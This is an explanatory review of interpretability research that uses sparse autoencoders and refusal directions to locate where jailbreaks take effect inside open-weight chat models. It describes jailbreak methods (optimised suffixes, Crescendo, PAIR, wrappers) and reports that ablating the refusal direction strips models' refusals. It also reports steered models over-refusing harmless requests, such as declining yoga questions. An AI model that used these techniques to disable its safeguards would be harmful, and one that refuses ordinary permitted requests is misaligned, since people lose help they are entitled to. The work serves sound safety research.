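# Using sparse autoencoder features to find where jailbreaks act inside open-weight chat models

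## Chat models, jailbreaks and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, as a short list of active features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. For example, one shown in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is active on phrases about online scams and fraudulent emails. Since 2024, researchers have used such features to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers need access to a model's internals to do this, so they mostly use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, chiefly Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

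The aim is to find the features that change whether a model refuses, and to use them to locate where inside the model a jailbreak takes effect. The interest is partly practical. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large open collection of SAEs, published by Google DeepMind. It lists detecting or fixing jailbreaks first among the real-world tasks that the collection might help with.

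### From prompt to reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B). The vector passes through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 42 in Gemma 2 9B). Each layer has an attention part, which fetches information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. Both add their output to the vector, which is called the residual stream at that token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

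Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream. Most searches for jailbreak features read and edit the model there. A token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

Software places the user's request inside a fixed chat template before the chat model receives it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) divides the resulting prompt into system tokens, instruction tokens and post-instruction tokens. System tokens come first and are the same for every prompt, so their vectors are the same too. Instruction tokens are the user's request. Post-instruction tokens follow the request and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Their text is also the same for every prompt, but their vectors vary because attention carries information into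 them from the request. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last post-instruction position. A harmful request could therefore affect the vectors at the harmful words, at the post-instruction tokens, or at both.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it into a chat model (also called an instruction-tuned model), partly by teaching it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A jailbreak stops the model from refusing but leaves its ability to answer intact. Experiments usually pair a plain harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers.

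Attackers have many ways to build the second prompt. Kumar and Ahuja mention role-play, encodings, translation into languages with little training data, suffixes optimised by computer search, and requests broken up or spread over several turns. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful division for locating the effect. Wrapper attacks embed the original request, word for word, in a template, while re-writer attacks paraphrase or replace it, often with the help of another language model.

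A wrapper leaves the request's tokens unchanged, so a researcher can compare their activations with and without it. Any difference must come from the text before the request, because information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones. A wrapper placed entirely after the request can only affect activations at later tokens. A re-writer attack does not allow this comparison, since the two prompts may not share a single token, and the researcher has to decide which positions in them correspond.

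Jailbreak experiments also need a judge to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal or as harmful. The simplest judge checks for stock phrases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve expressions, such as an apology or a statement of inability. Because this method measures only wording, it counts a reply as compliance if it politely avoids the question without using any of these expressions, and as a refusal if it apologises and then helps anyway.

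Assogba and colleagues measure harm instead. They use two judges from the StrongREJECT benchmark, a language model that follows a written rubric and a smaller model fine-tuned to reproduce the rubric's scores. Their safety score is one minus the average of the two judges' scores. They add a third judge that rates fluency on a five-point scale, because an edit that makes a model's answers incoherent also makes them harmless.

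### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Individual coordinates of the residual stream are hard to interpret, and the usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) states it, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the length along that direction gives the concept's strength. Only a few concepts are present at a time, but the model has more concepts than dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap and a single coordinate reflects many concepts. Editing that coordinate to change one behaviour then disturbs others. SAEs are based on this hypothesis, although it has known exceptions, such as concepts that seem to need several dimensions.

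Write h for the activation vector at one token and one layer. An SAE turns it into a list of feature strengths z and then back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(E h + a)

ĥ = D z + b

e = h − ĥ

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the vectors a and b. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. Each column of D is the decoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. The list z is much longer than h, with 16,000 to a million entries in the Gemma Scope SAEs, but only tens to a few hundred are above zero at any one token. The reconstruction error e is the part of h that the features fail to reproduce.

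Training pushes two ways. Lieberum and colleagues minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. A larger λ gives shorter lists and bigger errors. Other SAEs reach sparsity by different means. The early ones penalised the sum of the strengths; TopK SAEs keep the K largest strengths and drop the rest. The Gemma Scope design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and ignores anything below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Nowhere does anyone tell the SAE what to look for. If it ends up with a feature for threats or for apologies, that is because such a direction helped it to compress the activations.

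*Gemma Scope* measures reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a fraction of 22.6% for a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B with about 38 active features per token, and 18.6% for one with about 76. The features therefore fail to capture roughly a fifth of the variation at that layer, and searching through them cannot find it.

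SAE features have no labels at first, so researchers usually use a language model to describe them. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages on which a feature was most active, and asked for a description and a clarity score from 1 to 5. About one feature in ten showed no discernible pattern. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which the labelling model sees ten documents that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts feature descriptions for many SAEs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses the site for each feature's most activating tokens and its automatic explanation.

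Such labels describe what activates a feature, not necessarily what the feature does to the reply. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a label as a hypothesis that should predict the feature's activity on new text, including near misses chosen to test it. They also describe two properties of SAEs that complicate any search. In splitting, several features share one concept. In *Llama Scope*, for example, features similar to one for events harmful to humanity fall into groups for wars, pandemics, climate change and financial crises. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one in some contexts, so a general "danger" feature can stay inactive on a dangerous prompt even though the information is present.

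### Ablation, steering and patching

To learn whether a feature matters to the reply, researchers change it while the model runs. A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three features and no bias b. The activation is h = (3.0, 1.0). The decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder returns the strengths 2, 0 and 1.5. Decoding gives

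2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2)

and the error is e = (0.1, −0.2). Even here a coordinate mixes concepts: of the 2.9 in the first position, the first feature contributes 2.0 and the third 0.9.

Ablation means setting a feature's strength to zero. With the third feature at zero the decoder returns (2, 0). Adding the error back gives (2.1, −0.2), and the model carries on from there. Without that last step the model would carry on from (2, 0), and any change in its reply would reflect two edits, the loss of the feature and the loss of whatever the SAE had failed to capture. With a fifth of the variance in the error, the second edit can easily be the bigger one. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the careful version as

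h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list of strengths. It gives the same answer: (3.0, 1.0) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, −0.2).

Ablating a feature removes less than erasing its direction would. The activation extends 3.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.6 units along (0.6, 0.8), and the feature accounts for only 1.5 of them. The rest comes from the first feature, which overlaps with that direction, and from the error. Two experiments described as "removing" a direction can therefore involve quite different edits.

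Steering pushes a feature up or down by an amount the researcher chooses. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the Qwen developers' report on their own SAEs, gives the common form, h′ = h + αd, where d is the decoder vector and α is the size of the push. With α = 1 and the third feature, the toy activation moves to (3.6, 1.8). The feature does not have to be active beforehand. Dense steering uses the same formula with a direction taken straight from the activations. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Assogba and colleagues note that adding fixed amounts to any set of features is equivalent to adding one dense vector, so in that case the SAE's contribution is the choice of vector.

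Steering is awkward because the size of the push has to be chosen, and a push that is too small does nothing while one that is too large produces nonsense. Activation patching avoids this choice by copying a value from another run. If the third feature has strength 0.5 at the matching token of a reference prompt, patching lowers it from 1.5 to 0.5 and the activation becomes (2.4, 0.2). Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching because the model really produced the new strength and because that strength can differ from token to token. However, someone has to specify which tokens match.

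Patching every feature at every token would take far too many runs, so many searches begin with attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each patch. The researcher picks a measure of the output, computes its gradient with respect to h once, and multiplies the slope along each decoder vector by the change patching would make to that feature's activation. If the gradient in the toy case were (0.5, 1.0), the slope along (0.6, 0.8) would be 1.1, and lowering the third feature by 1 should lower the measure by about 1.1. Because this is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, it is good for ranking candidate features, but their effects then need to be checked with a real intervention.

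### What it means to locate a jailbreak's effect

The location of a jailbreak's effect can mean a layer, a token or a feature, and an experiment may identify one of these without identifying the others. Steering a single feature at layer 20 on every token of the prompt isolates the effect of that feature, but not the tokens where it matters. Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position tests that position without isolating a feature.

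Identifying the layer where a jailbreak acts requires the most care. The residual stream carries information forward, so an edit that works at layer 15 may work just as well at layers 14 and 16. A successful edit shows that the information is present at that layer and that later layers still respond to it, but a much earlier layer may have computed it first.

The evidence also varies in strength. The weakest finding is that a feature is active on harmful prompts, or more active on them than on harmless ones. That makes it a candidate, but it may only be responding to the vocabulary of the request. A stronger finding is that the feature is sufficient for refusal, meaning that raising it makes the model refuse a prompt it would otherwise have answered. To show that the feature is necessary, the researcher must separately find that removing it makes the refusal disappear.

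He, Wang and colleagues steered one refusal feature in Qwen3-4B upwards on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that tests for excessive refusal. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 3.2% to 51.6%. Steering the feature can therefore be sufficient to produce a refusal. It also produces refusals of harmless requests, so the result gives little reason to think that the model uses the feature to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

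In a control experiment by He and colleagues, steering a random feature cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%, which they attribute to indiscriminate disruption. A fall in refusals after an edit is therefore weak evidence by itself that the edited feature was needed, and must be compared with the effect of an equally large edit to something irrelevant. Conversely, ablating a feature the model does use may change nothing if the model has a second route to the same refusal. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the edits and contexts tested.

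### The SAEs that anyone can use

Few groups have the resources to train SAEs for a whole model. Training Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2. Almost everyone else downloads a finished suite, so they can search only the models and layers it covers. The table lists the residual-stream SAEs in four suites.

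| Suite | Released by | Models | Layers | Features per SAE | SAEs trained on chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All for 2B and 9B; three for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 9B only, at three layers |
| Llama Scope (2024) | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32,000 or 128,000 | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | All five sizes |
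| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen Team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen3.5-27B only |

Most of these SAEs were trained on base models, but refusal is a behaviour of chat models. Researchers commonly apply the base SAEs to the chat versions anyway, because tests showed that they reconstruct the chat models' activations with little extra loss. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the SAE release of the same name, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how they continued training each base SAE on conversations, with user prompts from two public chat datasets and replies from the Gemma models. Google DeepMind names jailbreaks and refusal among the behaviours that these chat SAEs should help to analyse.

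SAE coverage varies by layer. In Gemma Scope 2, every layer has SAEs with 16,000 and about 256,000 features, but the million-feature SAEs exist at only four layers of each model, so a study that relies on the finest features can report findings only at those layers. The first Gemma Scope has SAEs trained on the 9B chat model only at layers 9, 20 and 31. He, Wang and colleagues trained a suite on the chat versions of Qwen3, but for the 8B model it covers only the first nine of 36 layers. A search with those SAEs can identify only early layers, whatever happens in the later ones.

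## 2024: from one refusal direction to the first refusal features

The search for refusal features grew out of work that did not use SAEs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream could switch refusal off or on in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later studies adopted its method for choosing a layer and also faced the unanswered question of what the direction is made of.

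### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream h at every layer l and every post-instruction token i. For each combination of layer and token they subtracted one average from the other, a method called difference-in-means:

r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful requests − mean of h(l, i) over harmless requests

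Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so it yields 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested each candidate on 32 more harmful requests and 32 more harmless ones. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful requests, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it left the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged. To save time, they did not generate full replies for every candidate, but estimated refusal from the probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

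They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction close to the output may represent little more than the token "I". Removing it would stop the model from writing that word without affecting the earlier computation that led to it.

The chosen layers ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (Llama-2 70B) to just over three quarters (Qwen 72B), with most near the middle. The procedure selects the layer that supplies the most effective direction, which may not be the layer that computes refusal. It also could not have selected the instruction tokens or the final layers, because the search excluded them.

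### What removing and adding it did

Write r̂ for the chosen direction scaled to length one. Removing it from an activation means

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In the earlier toy case, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from h = (3.0, 1.0) leaves (1.44, −1.08). This changes h more than ablating the matching feature does. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token. They added it only at the layer it came from, at every token.

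The unedited models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. Removing the direction cut refusals sharply, and a judge model rated many of the replies unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Dense steering of this kind became the baseline for later work on SAE features because it is effective and takes little compute.

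The direction's importance to refusal varied with the model and the system prompt. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, a classifier counted 79.9% of Llama-2 7B's replies as harmful after the direction was removed. The figure was only 22.6% when the model had its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Llama-2 7B could evidently still refuse without the direction when its system prompt called for it. Qwen 7B did not start refusing again in this way, even when the researchers gave it Llama-2's system prompt.

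Arditi and colleagues also made an early attempt to see where a jailbreak acts. They ran 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B with no suffix, with one computer-optimised suffix that worked on that model, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the activation at the last token aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high with no suffix and with the random suffix, but the optimised suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

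A possible reason lies in the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. At the last token, these heads normally attend to the user's request, but when the optimised suffix was present, much of their attention moved to it. The harmful words are still in the prompt, but less information about them may reach the position where the reply begins. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

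These results don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They could not have separated these possibilities with their data, because they had filtered the requests so that the model refused the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages therefore reflects both the content of the requests and the model's responses to them.

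### Picking features from a refused prompt

An SAE is one way to separate such a mixture. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues trained SAEs on Phi-3 Mini, a small 32-layer chat model from Microsoft, and looked for single features that would make it refuse more often. They used TopK SAEs with 24,576 features, 32 of which are active at each token.

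O'Brien and colleagues began selecting features with one plainly harmful request that Phi-3 Mini refuses. They listed every feature that was active on at least two tokens of the refusal, 52 in all. They reasoned that because the SAE was so small, the list would probably include the features behind refusal. The method doesn't need harmless prompts for comparison or feature labels.

They then tested the 52 features one at a time by clamping, a form of steering that fixes a feature's strength at a chosen value whatever the text. They set each feature to 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark where many prompts use role-play or hypothetical framings. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features raised that rate, four of them by less than one percentage point. The two largest increases were to 97% and 84%. The other 39 features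 lowered the rate, some slightly and some substantially. The largest drop, to 34%, came from a feature for Western philosophy.

The second step, testing each feature, ruled out three quarters of those that were active during a refusal, because raising them did not promote refusal.

### Safer replies and worse answers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the strongest feature at different strengths. As the strength increased, the model refused more prompts, both safe and unsafe, and its benchmark scores fell. For the main tests, they chose a strength of 10 as a compromise and 12 for the greatest safety.

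| Measure | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
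| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak. An attacking language model starts with harmless questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns, backtracking when the target model refuses. The table gives the average over five topics, with about 100 conversations on each.

The improvement on Crescendo is less certain than the one on WildGuard. A system prompt that told Phi-3 Mini to be careful lowered the Crescendo average to 29.4%, below either steering strength, with almost no loss on the three knowledge and reasoning tests, though refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose to 55.2%. In another set of runs with a system prompt and no steering, the average was 71.2%. The difference between these two averages is larger than the whole effect reported for steering, and O'Brien and colleagues take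 this as a sign of how hard it is to rely on a language model as judge.

Much gentler steering was enough against optimised suffixes. Suffixes built for the unsteered Phi-3 Mini succeeded 53.8% of the time. Clamping the two best features to 4 each cut that to 13.0%, and the model lost three points on MMLU and none on GSM8K. An attacker who optimised suffixes against the steered model might do better.

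PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt for another, was much harder to stop. Its success rate fell only from 91.4% to 86.9% with the strongest feature held at 4, but dropped to 10.0% at 12. One possible explanation is that suffixes work mainly by suppressing the model's representation of refusal, as in Qwen 1.8B, so keeping a refusal feature active counteracts them. A rewritten request may instead contain less that would trigger a refusal in the first place. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used different judges and different numbers of features.

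Steering unexpectedly lowered the model's benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers; the steered model was wrong more often. Its MMLU scores fell in every subject category, including mathematics, and it developed a strong preference for option C. The SAE itself did not cause the fall, since replacing the activations with unsteered reconstructions lowered the MMLU score by only 2.3 points and did not lower the GSM8K score.

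Raising the philosophy feature could do more damage than raising the refusal feature. Forcing a single feature to a high value at every token therefore seems to be harmful in general, and a special conflict between safety and ability inside the model is unlikely. Steering only when a classifier had marked the prompt as unsafe avoided most of the damage. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU.

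O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same trade-off. At one setting, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

### Why activity says little about location

All these results come from layer 6, which O'Brien and colleagues chose based on SAE training loss, not any connection to refusal. They trained SAEs at six layers of Phi-3 Mini, from layer 0 to layer 30, and the layer 6 SAE had by far the lowest loss. They picked layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B for the same reason. Because they searched only that layer, the results don't show whether features at layer 12 or 18 would have worked better or worse.

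The 52 features came from the tokens of the refusal itself, and by the time the model processes the later words of an apology, it has already begun to refuse. A feature active on those words may respond to the wording of the apology and play no part in the decision to refuse. Clamping the feature at every token also hides which positions mattered.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's natural strength instead of clamping it to a fixed value. Even a hundredfold increase only slightly raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts, so the feature's natural strength on those prompts is far too low to affect the reply. The clamped runs show that an artificially high value is enough to cause refusal, but testing whether ordinary refusals need the feature would require ablating it. Studies from early 2025 onwards added other criteria to the search for refusal features, including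 alignment with the refusal direction and attribution patching.

He and colleagues still used activity-based selection in their 2026 work on Qwen3, combining it with the method of Arditi and colleagues. They first computed refusal directions for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B and used the selection rule to choose the layer. Then they gave each model a harmful request with a prewritten refusal, kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of that refusal, and tried each one. This left one feature per model, at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

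Steering with the features made both models refuse more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones. Measured by phrase matching, Qwen3-1.7B's refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 26.3% to 40.1%, and its refusals of safe ones from 4.3% to 18.3%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.5% to 54.9% and from 4.4% to 30.7%. On a set of blunter harmful instructions, Qwen3-4B's refusals rose from 76.0% to 93.0%, while its refusals of everyday harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 28.5%. In Qwen3-4B, refusals of safe prompts rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones on all three test sets, including XSTest. Stronger steering did not fix this, because past a certain strength refusals of unsafe prompts fell almost to zero.

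There was a better reason to choose layers 18 and 19 than layer 6, but the choice is no stronger as evidence of location. The dense method had already determined the layers before He and colleagues looked at any features, and they tried no features from other layers. A feature a fifth of the way through Phi-3 Mini and features just over halfway through the Qwen3 models can all raise refusal, as one would expect if later layers respond to whatever the residual stream carries to them.

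### More than one direction

The refusal direction has held up better than the claim that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether other directions could also control refusal. They started from random vectors and used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to train directions that raised refusal when added, lowered it when removed, and left replies to harmless requests unchanged. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the trained directions matched or outperformed difference-in-means and lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average.

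Wollschläger and colleagues then trained whole sets of directions at once. Each set is a cone that contains every non-negative weighted combination of a few perpendicular vectors. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, removed them from the model one at a time and scored the replies for harm. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly in higher-dimensional cones, especially in small models.

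Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, which they call representational independence, in which removing either direction must leave the model's alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. In each model, several directions passed this test and lowered refusal far more than random vectors did, although each new direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

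These results show that more than one direction can control refusal. They are weaker evidence of how many the model normally uses, since an optimiser can find directions that control refusal even if the model doesn't normally use them. The researchers also trained the new directions on target replies they had produced by steering with the original difference-in-means direction, which may have limited how different the new directions could be.

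Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also used difference-in-means but varied the types of request. They computed 11 directions for different kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

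Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, refusal rates for both halves rose together, in most cases to nearly 100%. The style of refusal varied by direction. One produced statements about not being human, and another produced brief expressions of confusion.

Removing a single category's direction stopped fewer refusals than removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the best single-category direction made the model stop refusing 14.1% of the prompts it had previously refused, compared with 81.1% for the mixture. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% for Llama-3 8B, and 73.5% and 87.1% for Qwen 7B. A direction can therefore be sufficient to cause every kind of refusal without being necessary for most of them.

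Joad and colleagues also came closest to identifying what makes up the direction. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they examined the features at the token just before the reply. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. A small set of features scored highly across the categories, while many others were specific to one or a few. For each category, the sum of the top-ranked features, weighted by their strengths, had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97 with that category's direction. The 11 directions therefore appear to be different mixtures of partly shared features.

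Some features in that core may not represent refusal. The automatic labels for the most widely shared features refer to harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation, which describe the request rather than the refusal. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered benign ones mixes harm with refusal, as the original averages did, and reading a single token position cannot separate them.

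Researchers still use the plain refusal direction as a measurement tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026, computes a refusal direction for each layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and measures how closely a question's activation aligns with it. The paper contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones.

Another revision splits the single refusal direction by token position. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction tokens and a refusal direction at the post-instruction tokens, and found that the two have separate effects. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

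## Early 2025: separating features for harm from features for refusal

Experiments in 2024 showed how to raise or lower refusal by intervening on a model, but not what triggers refusal when the model reads an ordinary harmful request. In early 2025, researchers began to look for causes earlier in the network. They found features tied to harmful content, and editing these features changed the activation of the refusal direction or of features resembling it. This work introduced the distinction between harm features and refusal features, and a two-step account of refusal in which harm features activate refusal features.

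### Tracing the refusal direction back to layer 5

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) divides refusal into three stages. In the early and middle layers, the model computes whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it writes the result to the residual stream along the refusal direction. Later layers read that signal and produce the words of the refusal. The paper studies the first stage, whereas Arditi's earlier work dealt with the second.

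The model was Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Lee and colleagues took the refusal direction r from layer 15 at the last post-instruction token and defined a refusal score there:

R = r · h(15, last token)

They then computed the gradient of R with respect to the layer 5 activation at every prompt token t. This gradient, G(t), is the direction in which a small change at layer 5 raises the refusal score fastest. For a feature with decoder vector d, they added up the slopes along d at all prompt tokens:

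score(d) = Σ d · G(t)

If a feature has a high score, adding a little of it at layer 5 should raise the refusal score ten layers later. The feature's decoder vector need not resemble the refusal direction, because the layers in between can convert one into the other.

Lee and colleagues wrote three harmless prompts that lie close to the border between refusal and compliance. The prompts ask how to hug a person, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. Gemma answers all three. For the hugging prompt, the top five features included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while features for harmless readings, such as greetings and farewells, had the most negative scores. The bacterium prompt gave features for death, infectious disease and the apocalypse, and the payment prompt gave features for scams, fakes and concealment.

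Steering with single features from these lists made Gemma refuse. Lee and colleagues steered only at the prompt tokens, not during the reply. Gemma's stated reasons for refusing matched the feature. For example, when they raised the scam feature, the model declined to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal score.

A reader of the post objected that models often invent a justification after they have begun to refuse, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the cause. The reply was that this is true in general, but that here the reasons did match the features being steered. In any case, the gradient and the steering are better evidence than the stated reasons.

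The test was very small. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and expected the features to be less interpretable for prompts far from the border. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. Summing over tokens also hides which words mattered.

The score also doesn't reflect how active a feature is, only what adding it would do. The sexual content feature may not have been active on the hugging prompt at all. The experiment therefore shows that some layer 5 features are sufficient to make the model refuse three harmless prompts, but it doesn't identify which features make it refuse a harmful one. Lee and colleagues suspected that their gradient would work poorly on harmful prompts, because the refusal score may already be so high that small changes hardly affect it.

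### Estimating the effect of every patch

Ranking the features behind an actual refusal requires both the slope and the amount each feature would change. Attribution patching multiplies the two. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a fast substitute for activation patching, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied it to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

Let m be a number computed from the model's output, z the strength of one feature at one token, and z′ its strength at the matching token of a reference run. Activation patching measures

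effect = m(z′) − m(z)

with the other inputs to the computation unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features at each of 32 layers, that would take more than a million runs for every token.

The shortcut comes from writing m(z′) as a Taylor series around z:

m(z′) = m(z) + m′(z)(z′ − z) + ½ m″(z)(z′ − z)² + …

Dropping everything after the second term and subtracting m(z) leaves

estimated effect = m′(z) × (z′ − z)

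One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the strengths, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these three passes in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to find which connections in a network matter for a task.

For refusal, m can be the probability of a token that starts a compliant reply minus the probability of "I", which starts many refusals. Suppose a feature has strength 4.0 on a refused prompt and 1.0 in the reference run, and the slope of m at 4.0 is −0.05. The negative slope means strengthening the feature shifts the model towards refusal. Patching changes the feature's strength by −3.0, so the estimated effect is (−0.05) × (−3.0) = +0.15, a shift towards compliance.

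This is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between 4.0 and 1.0. When a refusal is nearly certain, a small change to one feature may do little, and the slope may become steeper as the feature weakens. If the slope changed steadily from −0.05 at strength 4.0 to −0.14 at strength 1.0, the true effect would be +0.285, almost double the estimate. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points in that range. With ten equally spaced points, starting from the patched value, the estimate in this example becomes about +0.30. Each point requires a separate gradient calculation.

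Nanda expects the basic estimate to work for small pieces of an activation and to fail for a whole residual stream. SAE features are small pieces, and the estimate has worked well for them. Marks and colleagues found it accurate in Pythia-70M, a very small model, except in the earliest layers, where it was too low, so they used integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects for about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found a correlation above 0.999 at both.

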